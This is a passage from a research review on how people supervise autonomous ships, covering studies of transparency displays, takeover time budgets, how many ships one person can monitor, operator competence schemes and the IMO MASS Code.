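Showing a supervisor the automation's reasoning may lead them to understand the system better, agree with it more often, or catch its errors more often. Reports on transparency often merge these outcomes, but one can happen without the others. For example, suppose a ship holds its course because its software has classified a crossing ferry as overtaking. A supervisor who reads that label can explain why the ship isn't turning, but may still accept the label without looking at the ferry.

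To separate agreement from error detection, researchers mix wrong advice with correct advice and count how often people accept the correct advice and how often they reject the wrong advice. The invented figures below show why both counts matter.

| | Plain display | Display with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 80% | 95% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 60% | 50% |
| Right decisions if 1 piece of advice in 4 is wrong | 75% | 84% |
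| Right decisions if 1 piece of advice in 500 is wrong | 80% | 95% |

With the reasons on display, people make more right decisions overall, because most of the advice is correct and they accept more of it. They also score higher on d′, a standard measure of how well people tell correct advice from wrong advice:

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

H is the share of correct advice that people accept, F is the share of wrong advice that they accept, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. In the example, d′ rises from about 1.1 to 1.6, but people accept 50% of the wrong advice instead of 40%. An experimenter could therefore truthfully report that a display improved both accuracy and discrimination, even though people accepted more wrong advice when using it.

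### Seventeen experiments, none of them on ships

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched for experiments that compared different amounts of transparency in safety-critical work. They screened 1,575 papers and kept 17. Just over half came from the military, and none came from shipping. Twelve used students or other people without experience of the job, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people.

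The benefit of transparency depended on the participants' task. The review's best evidence on catching errors comes from six experiments in which participants responded to the automation's proposals. In three of them, more transparency helped participants both to accept correct proposals and to reject wrong ones. None of the six found an increase in workload.

In five other experiments, participants supervised the automation and stepped in when necessary. In these, more transparency tended to go with better awareness, lower workload and better performance. In the last six, participants only monitored the automation, and the results were unclear. Hardly any of these six measured performance, because participants had no task besides monitoring.

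A remote supervisor spends most of a quiet watch monitoring, and responds to a proposal only when the ship's system requests approval. The favourable results therefore apply better to a centre where ships request approval before changing course than to one where they change course without it.

In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson describe one set of experiments from the review, which used licensed nuclear operators. In the first two experiments, the automation controlled individual components, and most of the information about it appeared beside those components on the operators' usual screens. Operators responded faster to disturbances and detected more of them. In the third, software carried out a cold start-up of the whole plant, and separate displays showed what it was doing. Operators gained no awareness from these displays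 and detected fewer abnormal readings.

Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not watch both the plant and the software, and that the extra displays drew attention away from the plant. A navigation system that plans and steers a whole passage is more like the start-up software than an automatic valve. This is a reason to show the system's reasoning on the radar picture or chart that the supervisor is already watching, rather than on a separate screen.

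### What navigators understood

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues then asked 34 navigators to interpret the display of a system that avoids collisions and groundings (*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, 2024). They created sixteen traffic situations, some simple and some complex, and varied the display over four levels of transparency, which differed in what they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

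More transparency improved the navigators' awareness without adding to their workload. Complex traffic reduced their awareness, increased their workload and slowed them down, but with more transparency they understood the system's reasoning well even in complex traffic. However, they took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display also showed its reasoning. The researchers therefore advise caution where time is short, as it would be in Porathe's sketch of a hand-over with a 36-second countdown.

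These results are good evidence that the layers work as their designers intended, and the participants were the right people to test them on. However, the navigators were asked to interpret the system, not to look for its errors. A navigator who correctly reports that the software has classified the ferry as overtaking has understood the software, even if the classification is wrong. The experiment therefore does not show whether the same navigators would have objected to a bad manoeuvre.

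By contrast, Madsen and colleagues (2024) found uneven effects on awareness and noticed a tendency towards passive decisions when they gave nautical students and licensed navigators layers made up of labels, diagrams and simulations. They measured awareness by questioning the participants in a simulator.

Participants preferred the layers that help with projection, and these may contribute to the passivity. A simulation of the next ten minutes predicts where each ship will be, which a navigator would otherwise have to estimate. Endsley and Kiris had found that people understand a situation less well when they are given a decision than when they work it out themselves. A simulation also repeats the software's mistakes, so if the software fails to detect a kayak, the supervisor could see a convincing simulation of a safe passage with the kayak missing. Madsen and colleagues did not establish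 that the simulations caused the passivity, so this explanation needs a separate test.

### A forecast that assumes nobody else will turn

Navigators' opinions help explain why projection is popular. In *Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*, Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2022) studied Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring, a system from the equipment maker Wärtsilä that suggests changes of course or speed and can show on the chart how a manoeuvre would unfold.

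Nineteen Swedish participants, seven of them final-year students, sailed three scenarios in a bridge simulator, some with the system and some without. Three people sailed at a time, each commanding a different ship in the same traffic. The researchers set the system to keep ships at least half a nautical mile apart and to make its suggestions 20 to 24 minutes before the closest approach.

In interviews afterwards, the participants described the system as an adviser that helped them picture how the traffic might develop, which most navigators find difficult. Fifteen of the nineteen had been positive about such support before they started, and the other four were neutral. The study shows what navigators value in such a tool, but it was not designed to count how often they spotted bad advice.

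The system assumes that other ships will hold their course and speed, and a supervisor would have to remember this while watching its forecasts. In the earlier crossing, the autonomous ship heads north at 12 knots and turns 40 degrees to starboard to pass behind the ferry. The two ships pass 1.28 nautical miles apart if the ferry carries on west, but only 0.30 nautical miles apart if it turns 30 degrees to port at the same moment, perhaps to head for its berth. The forecast would show the larger clearance until the ferry began to turn. A display could state the assumption beside the forecast, or draw a second track for the most likely turn. The supervisor could then check either one against a ferry timetable or a radio call.

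### Trust rises and falls for other reasons

Some researchers measure trust because they expect a supervisor who trusts a system to the right degree to check it at the right moments. Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation*, tracked the trust of 26 people with varied maritime experience as an autonomous ship dealt with a vessel approaching from starboard. Trust rose slowly while the ship sailed normally. It dropped sharply when the ship chose and carried out its manoeuvre, then partly recovered.

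Participants trusted the ship more when it followed the COLREGs and turned at a sensible time, and less when it turned very early or at the last moment. So people react to poor behaviour they can see. A late turn is easy to notice because the other vessel keeps getting closer. But a turn towards an undetected kayak would probably still earn trust if it followed the rules and came at the right time.

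Trust also predicts behaviour poorly. A meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens found no significant correlation across individuals between how much people trusted automation and how much they depended on it. A designer therefore can't tell from a supervisor's trust score how often that supervisor will reject a bad manoeuvre.

### Trials in which the system was wrong

In *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023) tested seven final-year deck officer students with a system that gave poor advice. They told the students that they were in a remote operations centre, in charge of eight ships. When a ship raised a red flag, the student went to its simulated bridge and had at least 60 seconds before a manoeuvre was due. The set-up closely matches the Norwegian simulator trial in which officers disagreed about when to intervene,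 and the two accounts may describe the same sessions.

The display showed only a suggested route, which the ship would follow unless the student stepped in. An experienced navigator had drawn the routes. In four of the eight encounters the route was deliberately poor, although it would not have caused a collision. When the researchers asked afterwards whether any suggestion had been misleading, two of the seven students said no.

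One encounter shows how a route displayed without its reasoning can mislead. Two ships were approaching from starboard. The suggested route passed behind the nearer ship and then turned to port to leave more room for the other, but students thought it turned to port and passed ahead of both. The suggestion was poor and they were right to be uneasy about it, but they had misread it. All seven students wanted to run the situation forward, and four wanted to see which COLREG rule the system had applied. These requests are useful to designers, but the trial can't show whether meeting them would help people reject bad routes, because everybody used the same display.

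In *When Transparency Fails*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022) had participants steer a simulated ship clear of another with the help of software that recommended a turn. Some participants also saw the software's confidence level, which was tied to the difficulty of the encounter. People who followed the recommendation passed at a safer distance, but showing the confidence level neither increased overall compliance nor made manoeuvres safer.

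In Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg's *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), the software recommended the wrong direction in 4 of the 32 encounters that required a turn. Participants knew that it was imperfect but not how often it failed. They followed it less in difficult encounters, where it was also less reliable. The researchers attribute this to participants losing trust in the software on hard problems after seeing it fail on them. In a related experiment, participants received a score after every encounter, so they could learn where the advice was weak. A ship's supervisor seldom gets such prompt feedback, because a poor manoeuvre usually ends without a collision.

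Overall compliance is also an insensitive measure of error detection. Suppose a participant follows all 32 recommendations, four of which are wrong, and a better display then leads that person to reject two of the wrong ones. The participant now catches half the errors instead of none, but compliance drops only from 100% to 94%. A display that helps supervisors catch errors should lower compliance slightly, so an experimenter who hopes compliance will rise is looking for a different benefit.

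The related experiment, with 72 psychology students, had a more encouraging result. The researchers told participants in advance that the software weighed passing distance, efficiency and the collision rules. Participants followed its advice more often than those in an earlier study and passed at safer distances. But the software in the earlier study had not taken the collision rules into account, so the students may have followed the new version because its advice looked more like proper seamanship rather than because its reasoning had been explained.

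### Why reliable systems make reasons less useful

Studies of people directing uncrewed military vehicles come closer to separating agreement with the automation from detection of its errors. In Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose one of two vehicles for each of 200 missions. Software recommended a vehicle and was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, the display also showed which conditions the software had factored in and their predicted effects on each vehicle. With that information, the students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and found the work easier.

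A label stating that the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident did not help students overall. When the label read "somewhat" confident, they rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice. They were more suspicious in general, but no better at telling wrong advice from correct advice.

Tatasciore and colleagues also report that in two of their group's earlier studies, transparency helped people mainly by making them accept correct advice more often, and did less to make them reject wrong advice. In a study by Bhaskara and colleagues, people with more transparency rejected wrong advice less often than people with less. The invented table above shows how that can happen even as the number of right decisions goes up.

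The most important result for ships comes from Gegoff and colleagues' *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. They varied the software's reliability and transparency, and told participants how reliable it was. More transparency helped people reject wrong advice when the software was less reliable. When it was highly reliable, people accepted more of the wrong advice, and transparency did not correct this. The researchers suspect that participants had stopped examining the software's reasons closely.

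An owner will deploy an autonomous ship only if it is far more reliable than the software in any of these experiments. If the suspicion is correct, supervisors will pay least attention to the reasoning of the ships most likely to sail without a crew. The participants made quick, repeated choices about vehicles on a map, so the effect could be weaker in professional navigators, who know how serious a collision can be. It could also be stronger, because a navigator might see thousands of sound manoeuvres before a bad one.

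Transparency may help even less when a situation keeps changing. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, a 2023 study, used a task modelled on finding suspicious ships on a naval radar screen. Automated aids that directed attention were useful, but transparency did not improve performance.

### Where the evidence overlaps

Jose and colleagues came close to testing this in 2026, when they asked four experienced deck officers to accept or decline a planned manoeuvre. All four accepted the plan in both encounters with a single vessel. In one encounter with two vessels, three declined and wanted to talk to the other ships and choose an alternative manoeuvre that broke a COLREG rule. The display had shown them that alternative, with an explanation comparing it with the planner's choice.

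The researchers had not planted any errors, so officers who declined were exercising professional judgement, not catching a mistake. The officers could also pause and rewind the video. It was unclear from their ratings whether the explanations gave them enough information to decide, and the researchers warn that some of the enthusiasm may be due to novelty.

The table compares the trials that bear on ships most directly, along with the largest of the vehicle studies.

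| Study | Participants | Task | Planned system errors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van de Merwe and colleagues, 2024 | 34 navigators | Interpret a collision-avoidance display | Not a detection test | Better awareness, no extra workload, slower reading |
| Madsen and colleagues, 2024 | Students and licensed navigators | Use transparency layers in a simulator | Not a detection test | Uneven awareness, more passive decisions |
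| Aylward and colleagues, 2022 | 19 navigators and students | Sail with and without advice | Not a detection test | Navigators valued the forecasts |
| Song and colleagues, 2025 | 26 people with varied experience | Rate trust during an encounter | Some badly timed turns | Trust fell during manoeuvres |
| Madsen and colleagues, 2023 | 7 students | Accept or change a route after an alert | Poor route in 4 of 8 encounters | Two students recalled no misleading advice |
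| Pharmer and colleagues, 2022 and 2025 | 72 students in one of two experiments | Choose a turn with advice | Wrong turn in 4 of 32 encounters | No benefit from confidence values |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024 | 131 students | Choose a vehicle with advice | Wrong advice in 25% of missions | More accurate use of advice |
| Jose and colleagues, 2026 | 4 officers | Accept or decline a manoeuvre | None | Officers found the explanations helpful |

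Most trials with navigators measured understanding or opinion, and most of the evidence on how people respond to wrong advice comes from students. The students received wrong advice often, in an eighth to a half of their decisions, and no participant had to sit through a long, uneventful watch first. The results justify using transparency to help supervisors understand a ship, but not counting it as a safeguard in a safety case, where the owner would need evidence that supervisors catch errors in time.

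### A trial that could settle the question

A convincing trial would put qualified navigators in a simulated remote operations centre for a full four-hour watch. Half would see only the ship's planned track, and half would also see the automation's reasoning. Late in the watch, the automation would make one error. The researchers would record whether each navigator noticed it and, if so, whether there was still time to turn the ship safely.

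Researchers would need to plant different kinds of error, because showing the software's reasoning should help supervisors catch some more than others. In the crossing with the ferry, the ship might plan a starboard turn of only 10 degrees, misclassify the ferry as overtaking, or miss a kayak on its new track. Supervisors would need to be able to detect each error from a source other than the software's account, such as the camera or a radar echo. If nothing showed the kayak, a navigator's failure to notice it couldn't be used to judge the display.

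Some test watches should contain no automation errors. Without them, a display that made navigators nervous would look like a success, because people who take over constantly will interrupt every bad manoeuvre as well as many good ones.

The main obstacle is the number of navigators needed. Suppose 40% catch the error with the plain display and 60% catch it when the display also shows the automation's reasons. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the researchers would need nearly 100 navigators for each display, each meeting one error. With four-hour watches, testing a single kind of error would take almost 800 hours in the simulator, not counting watches without an error. Having each navigator stand several watches would reduce the number needed, but navigators who have already met one error will be looking for another.

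Remote centres could share the work by adding such a watch to their operators' regular simulator training and pooling the results. Jose and colleagues call for trials in realistic simulators or working centres, although they want to compare types of explanation. If all the centres planted the same few errors, they could compare their displays and find out whether a display that helps operators notice when the automation applies the wrong rule also helps them notice when it misses a kayak.

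## How many ships can one person supervise, and how long does it take to regain awareness?

A supervisor must recognise a bad manoeuvre while the ship still has room to correct it, and another ship may need help at the same moment. The longer a supervisor takes to regain awareness of one ship, the fewer ships they can supervise.

### Five minutes from alert to command

Suppose two ships are meeting head-on, each at 12 knots, so that the distance between them shrinks at 24 knots. The autonomous ship alerts its supervisor when they are 4 nautical miles apart, and it has to start turning by the time they are 2 miles apart. Let a be the distance at the alert, m the distance at which the manoeuvre must begin, v the closing speed, and L the total delay on the data link. The supervisor then has a time

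T = (a − m)/v − L.

With no delay, T is 2/24 of an hour, or 5 minutes. In that time the supervisor has to notice the alert, understand the encounter, decide what to do and send the command. The delay counts twice, because the alert has to reach the shore and the command has to travel back. At 5 seconds each way, 4 minutes 50 seconds remain. If the link also drops out for a minute just after the ship raises the alert, the supervisor has 3 minutes 50 seconds.

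As an invented example, the supervisor might take 20 seconds to notice the alert, 3 minutes to understand the encounter, 1 minute to decide and 20 seconds to enter the command. With the 10-second delay, that leaves 10 seconds of the 5 minutes to spare. Understanding the encounter takes most of the time, so a faster link would help very little. Raising the alert a mile earlier would add two and a half minutes, but it would also produce more alerts about encounters that would have resolved themselves. A fallback manoeuvre that immediately halved the ship's own speed would extend the 5 minutes to 6 minutes 40 seconds.

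### How long masters say they need

The 3 minutes for understanding has some support from ships with crews. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025) surveyed 47 master mariners about times when a junior officer had called them to the bridge. They reasoned that a ship is more or less autonomous for a captain resting in a cabin, who has not been following events and then has to understand them and take charge.

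Thirty-eight of the 47 had answered an emergency call, on average about 11 times in their careers. The masters estimated that they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. The longest estimates were 10 minutes for an emergency and 30 for a routine call. Nine masters gave 5 minutes for an emergency, which would have used all the available time in the head-on encounter before they started to decide. The estimates had almost no correlation with experience.

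The researchers also asked about particular calls and how much time the master had to act.

| Call | Time to respond and understand | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent emergency | 3.2 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
| Most stressful emergency | 3.1 minutes | 8.1 minutes |

Even the stressful calls left masters an average of 5 minutes to decide and act. The average may not reflect the worst cases, since a master who needed 10 minutes may have been one of those with the least time. Masters most often named collision avoidance as the most stressful reason for a call, although they know this work well. Wróbel and colleagues suspect that junior officers had called the masters too late.

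These times may not apply to a remote operations centre, where regaining awareness could take more or less time. A supervisor at a console saves the time it takes to climb to the bridge. But a master has only one ship, knows it well, and on reaching the bridge can look out of the window and ask the officer what has happened. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 masters rated the officer's briefing as fully effective, while only 18 gave the bridge's alarms and messages that rating. A supervisor ashore would have to start with the alarms and messages alone.

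The figures also come from memory, sometimes of events years earlier, and only 37 of the masters answered every question. Experiments would be better evidence, but there are few. *Foundation models on the bridge* cites early results from highly automated inland vessels suggesting that people would need more than 20 seconds to take over, even in simplified scenarios. Designers would do best to treat that figure as a minimum, since a supervisor has more to work out in a real encounter.

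### One vessel or three

The most direct evidence on how many ships one person can supervise comes from a simulator experiment reported in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024). In it, 32 people supervised automated vessels and had to step in twice. The first time, the automation detected a critical event and handed over control. The second time, the participant had to detect the event and take over without help. The researchers varied five conditions at random.

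| Condition | Versions compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Gamers or navigators | Both had useful skills, and neither group did better than the other |
| Monitoring before the event | 5 or 30 minutes | More monitoring affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance |
| Number of vessels | One or three | Worse performance with three |
| Time available to act | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse performance with 20 seconds |
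| Decision support | Present or absent | Worse performance without it |

Performance was worse with three vessels than with one, even though participants had been watching for half an hour at most. A centre cannot set a limit from this result, because it doesn't show whether performance with two vessels would be acceptable or how much worse it would be with six. The time windows were also much shorter than the 5 minutes in the head-on encounter. They are realistic for a small ferry near a quay or a last-moment failure, but a supervisor with several minutes might cope better with three ships than these participants did.

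If a centre decides how many ships each person can supervise by assuming that decision-support software will help with each event, it needs a plan for reducing that number when the software fails.

"Neither group excelled" doesn't mean that the gamers and navigators were equally good, because the study was small. Five conditions with two versions each make 32 combinations, one for every participant, so an even split would put 16 people in each group being compared. Groups of that size give a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is large, about one standard deviation. *Human Factor Influences on Supervisory Control of Remotely Operated and Autonomous Vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and Cheng, 2023), a preprint of the study, reports that the gamers did better in some cases, depending on the number of vessels and on decision support. The abstract of the published paper no longer reports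 that advantage. An effect that depends on a combination of two conditions, such as background and number of vessels, rests on about eight people in each group, so it can easily disappear in a different analysis.

The finding on monitoring time is the easiest to misread, because it does not show that long quiet watches do little harm. The longer period was 30 minutes, which is about when attention started to decline in Mackworth's experiments with the pointer on a dial. A supervisor on watch might wait hours or weeks for an event. Volunteers in a simulator also expect something to happen. Everybody faced the handover before the takeover, so when they had to detect an event unaided, they had just been through one and had reason to expect another.

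### The fan-out estimate

Researchers who study ground robots have a formula for the number of machines that one person can manage. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number fan-out, and derive it from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, use two times to calculate it. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to bring it back to its best. The fan-out is

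N = NT/IT + 1.

If a ship can go 20 minutes without attention and then needs 4 minutes of it, the supervisor can attend to five other ships in between, for a total of six. MUNIN's hourly routine of ten minutes per ship also gives six (50/10 + 1). Near a harbour, a ship might need 5 minutes of attention after every 5 minutes alone, so one person can manage only two.

For a mixed fleet, Crandall and colleagues check each robot separately. A fleet is feasible only if every robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to deal with all the others:

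NTᵢ ≥ sum of ITⱼ over every other robot j.

By this check, a supervisor with six ships in open water can keep only two when one of them reaches its harbour. That ship can now wait only 5 minutes, but the other five need 20 minutes of attention between them, so the supervisor has time for just one of the five. A centre that assigns ships by the average for the whole voyage would miss this drop.

More capable automation does not always let one person supervise more ships, either. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot may run longer by itself but take so much effort to instruct that the gain disappears. Something similar could happen at sea, because software that handles ordinary encounters leaves the supervisor with the unusual ones. If a more capable ship could go 60 minutes without attention but each problem took 15 minutes to sort out, the fan-out would be five, one fewer than before.

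The formula was developed for robots that lose time when they perform poorly. A search robot that waits in front of a rock for its operator finds fewer targets, but a ship that waits too long may hit something. For ships, a centre should therefore use the shortest neglect time it can reasonably expect, rather than the average.

Crandall and colleagues estimate interaction time from experiments with one robot, in which a second task, such as mental arithmetic, occupies the person between visits. Their estimate includes the time people need to catch up when they return, during which the robot's performance may keep declining. If a ship's supervisor needs 2 minutes to catch up before 4 minutes of useful work, the interaction time is 6 minutes, and the number of ships one person can supervise falls from six to four. Catching up probably takes longer with a larger fleet. Olsen and Goodrich warn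 that interaction effort grows with the number of robots because the operator has to remember what state each one is in, so an estimate from one robot will tend to overstate how many a person can supervise.

Other researchers have found the fan-out estimate too cautious. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* examined robots surveying an area, with interaction and neglect times that varied. It reports that the largest manageable team was always at least as big as the estimate, and that the order in which the person served the robots affected its size. These findings are useful when a robot can wait its turn without much harm. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) say that their model, which takes more account of the human, is more accurate than earlier ones. Nobody has yet shown that any of these models predicts how many ships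 a person can safely supervise.

### When several ships need help at once

Fan-out assumes that the ships take turns. In the example with six ships, each needs attention for 4 minutes in every 24, or one-sixth of the time. If those needs arise at random and independently, the chance that exactly k ships need attention at a given moment is

P(k) = C(6, k) (1/6)ᵏ (5/6)⁶⁻ᵏ,

where C(6, k) is the number of ways to choose k ships from six. No ship needs attention 33% of the time, and exactly one does 40% of the time. For the remaining 26%, two or more ships need the same person. That is about an hour in a four-hour watch. With three ships instead of six, the figure falls to 7%, or 18 minutes.

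Any wait uses up part of the time budget. Suppose the alert about the head-on encounter arrives while the supervisor is doing a 4-minute job on another ship. If the supervisor finishes the job first, the wait will be 2 minutes on average, which leaves 3 of the 5 minutes, about as long as the masters needed just to understand the situation. If the job has only just started, finishing it leaves 1 minute. The supervisor can drop the job instead, but then has to catch up on the other ship again later.

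When a supervisor has to take over one ship, the obvious solution is to have extra staff watch the others. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote operation of automated road vehicles, repeats a question from earlier research about how many additional operators are needed when one person watching N vehicles has to take over one of them. For ships, the answer depends heavily on whether problems on different ships occur independently, and bad weather makes them coincide. A gale can slow several ships, blur their cameras and cause false alarms on all of them in the same hour.

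The table compares two invented fleets of six ships. In both, each ship needs attention one-sixth of the time on average. In the first fleet, the ships need attention independently of one another. In the second, they share the same weather, which is bad a fifth of the time. Each of these ships needs attention half the time in bad weather and one-twelfth of the time in good weather.

| Operators sharing the six ships | Time with a ship waiting, independent needs | Time with a ship waiting, shared weather |
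|---|---|---|
| One | 26% | 24% |
| Two | 6% | 14% |
| Three | 0.9% | 7% |

With one operator, the two fleets look almost the same, and an owner who recorded only average workload could not tell them apart. Adding a second and third operator nearly eliminates waiting in the first fleet. In the second, a ship is still waiting 7% of the time with three operators, almost always in bad weather, when waiting is most dangerous. Spreading each operator's ships over different sea areas would help more than keeping the same number in one place, although the operator would then have to follow several weather systems and know several coasts.

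### Ratios in 2026

*Foundation models on the bridge* reports that most remote operations centres still assign one operator to one vessel, and that there is no known published demonstration of one person supervising several vessels robustly in realistic conditions. Marine Technology News' *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet* (June 2026) describes survey companies as beginning to move from one operator per vessel to operators who oversee several. It warns of cognitive overload but does not propose how many vessels one operator should oversee.

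Companies' announcements can make the change sound more advanced than it is. Ocean Infinity says that one centre oversees several vessels at once, but the centre may have as many operators as vessels. The clearest ratio in actual use is in Norway, where one chief engineer ashore looks after the engines of three ships while people aboard still navigate. The ferry company that Man and Persson visited expected two navigators and an engineer to share four to six ferries, or two to three ferries per navigator.

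The SEAMLESS research project plans for a varying workload. As Krogness describes it, a shore crew normally sees only the most critical information about each of its ships. When one ship has a problem, the screens switch to the full view that an operator of a single remote vessel has now. If several ships have problems at once, another shore crew takes over responsibility. This is sensible for independent faults, but the second crew starts with no knowledge of the situation and needs a few minutes to catch up. In a gale, it may also be busy with its own ships.

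Regulators have so far let companies decide how many ships one person can supervise. According to *Developing Human–Autonomy Teaming Strategies for Maritime Cyber Security Resilience*, IMO's principles allow one master to oversee one or more autonomous ships at a time. The Code that IMO adopted in May 2026 is voluntary for now. In the opinion article *The MASS Code*, Ramidi, who works in ship operations, says that shipping companies will have to set the limit themselves. He wants them to base staffing on "credible worst-case demand, not average workload", and the table above illustrates why.

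### Evidence that would justify a ratio

A centre can start collecting the evidence while it still has one operator for each ship. If it records when each ship needed a person and for how long, it can compare the records of six ships and count how often more than one needed a person at the same time. Real records would include the gales and busy evenings that are left out of a calculation that assumes the ships are independent. Ramidi wants owners to use the Code's voluntary period to document near misses, interventions, communication outages and false alarms, and wants companies to report them in a comparable form.

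Such records may overstate how often a ship needs help, because an operator with only one ship has time to step in early. Olsen and Goodrich found that people often intervene before a robot detects any trouble, especially if they don't trust it. The records would also understate how long each intervention takes, because the operator never has to catch up after working on another ship.

Simulator trials could supply the missing times. The trials would need qualified supervisors, several hours of quiet monitoring, and some events in which two ships need help at the same time. The centre should then compare the time available with the slow responses rather than the average response. If supervisors take 3 minutes on average but one in ten takes longer than 8, at least one in ten will respond too late for a ship that allows 5 minutes.

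The rarer the centre wants failures to be, the more evidence it needs. To show with 95% confidence that a ship has to wait beyond its time budget less than once in 1,000 hours, the centre would need about 3,000 hours of records, or 125 days around the clock, even if no ship waited too long in that time. Those days would have to include a fair share of bad weather, since records from a calm summer would underestimate the failure rate in November. A major software update would also weaken the evidence, because it can change how often ships call for help and what they call about.

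## Who should supervise, and with what skills, authority and responsibility?

The number of ships one person can supervise also depends on that person's expertise. A supervisor who recognises a crossing situation at a glance regains awareness faster than one who has to work it out, and one who must first fetch an expert is slower still. Companies and researchers disagree about whether the supervisor should be an experienced navigator, a systems specialist, or a non-expert who passes anomalies on to others.

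### Navigator, systems specialist or filter

The best argument for a navigator as supervisor is that some decisions need a navigator's judgement when the software can't cope. The COLREGs leave "safe distance" to judgement, and judging whether a ferry is about to turn for its berth takes experience of how ferries behave. OMS Group's decision to put master mariners at its controls in Singapore fits this reasoning. The argument is weaker for long periods of monitoring, because navigators then practise few of the skills they were appointed for.

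A systems specialist knows the ship's software, sensors and data link. If the ship handles ordinary navigation by itself, many of the problems that reach the supervisor will be faults in the automation. The crews of the Royal Majesty and the Manawanui were wrong about what their equipment was doing, and a specialist might have known what to check. But a specialist who finds that the radar has failed still has to decide where the ship should go without it.

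The non-expert watches for anything odd and hands it to someone qualified. BOAUT's experienced participants explained away real warnings. A person with orders to pass on every warning, and no theory about which ones are harmless, has less opportunity to do so. Lower wages are another, weaker reason to use non-experts.

The filter delays the expert's response. In the earlier head-on encounter, there were 5 minutes between the alert and the last moment to turn. If the filter takes 1 minute to notice and describe the problem, and the expert then needs the 3 minutes that masters estimated for an emergency, 1 minute remains to decide and send the command. The expert may also start ignoring alerts if nine in ten are false and the filter forwards them all.

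Experiments haven't settled what background supervisors need. Neither gamers nor navigators excelled in the trial by Veitch and colleagues, while Asplund and Ulfvengren wanted an expert in maritime hazards who need not be an expert navigator. A centre can handle this disagreement more easily by setting requirements for each task. Steering to a berth requires a ship handler, for example, while diagnosing a sensor fault requires a specialist. A filter could reasonably watch a ship in mid-ocean if there is half an hour to respond and an expert is free to answer.

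### Competence schemes

According to Neurohr and colleagues, the European Maritime Safety Agency's CMOROC study (2023) worked out what people in a remote centre would have to do for a small container ship, a passenger and vehicle ferry and a bulk carrier, then used those tasks to derive the competences they would need. Its list of competences builds on STCW, the international convention on training and watchkeeping for seafarers.

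DNV, the classification society, has a standard for the competence of remote operators and a companion document on certifying them. In Britain, the government has competency tables, and the industry body Maritime UK first published a voluntary code of practice in 2017.

| Scheme | What it offers | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| CMOROC | A catalogue of skills based on STCW, as the basis for a basic and an advanced curriculum | Study for a European agency |
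| DNV-ST-0324 and DNV-RP-0323 | Skills and knowledge in communication, navigation, machinery and cargo, and a way to certify operators | Class society's standard and recommended practice |
| UK government's competency tables | Required abilities, including recognising when an automated system needs intervention | National requirement |
| Maritime UK's code of practice | Guidance on operators' training alongside design and operation | Voluntary industry code |
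| IMO's MASS Code | High-level provisions, with STCW as an option for roles ashore | Non-mandatory international code |

A certificate of competence shows only what somebody can do when paying attention to the task. Noticing a fault that raises no alarm, in the sixth hour of a watch over six ships, also depends on the display and the workload. An owner therefore needs separate evidence of situation awareness, however well qualified the staff are.

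IMO has postponed detailed training standards. Its *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* sets out three steps: general provisions in the current Code, guidance during a trial "experience-building phase", and mandatory standards later. Until then, each flag state (the country where a ship is registered) may consider whether STCW's standards should apply to people in the centre.

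A flag state may also designate a remote centre as directly associated with the ship's bridge. STCW requires the officer of the watch to be on the bridge or in a directly associated location, such as the chartroom, so an officer hundreds of kilometres away could then count as present. One delegation objected that nobody yet had enough experience of remote centres to decide whether they qualify.

According to a proposal on the Code's human-element chapter published by the Council of the EU, the International Labour Organization is responsible for labour and social issues concerning remote operators. Different bodies may therefore write the rules on what supervisors must know and the rules on their working hours.

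### What the MASS Code requires of a centre

IMO adopted the MASS Code in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. The Code, annexed to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), covers cargo ships under the SOLAS convention and their remote operations centres, where the flag state considers other rules impracticable or insufficient. It is non-mandatory, so its provisions mostly use "should".

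Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and IACS pointed out in *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (February 2026) that the draft referred to the supervisor as "remote operator", "ROC operator", "operator" and "human operator", but they could not agree on what to do about it. The adopted Code defines a remote operator as a qualified person employed or engaged to "operate some or all of the functions" of a ship from a centre. The definition doesn't mention monitoring, so it is unclear whether it includes a non-expert who only watches and reports anomalies.

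*IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (Shipping Telegraph, 2026) reports that the people responsible for managing the ship, aboard or ashore, should be able to supervise the system, interpret its output, verify its decisions, and intervene or override it. Verifying its decisions is the hardest of these, because Bainbridge's objection to having people check a faster computer applies here.

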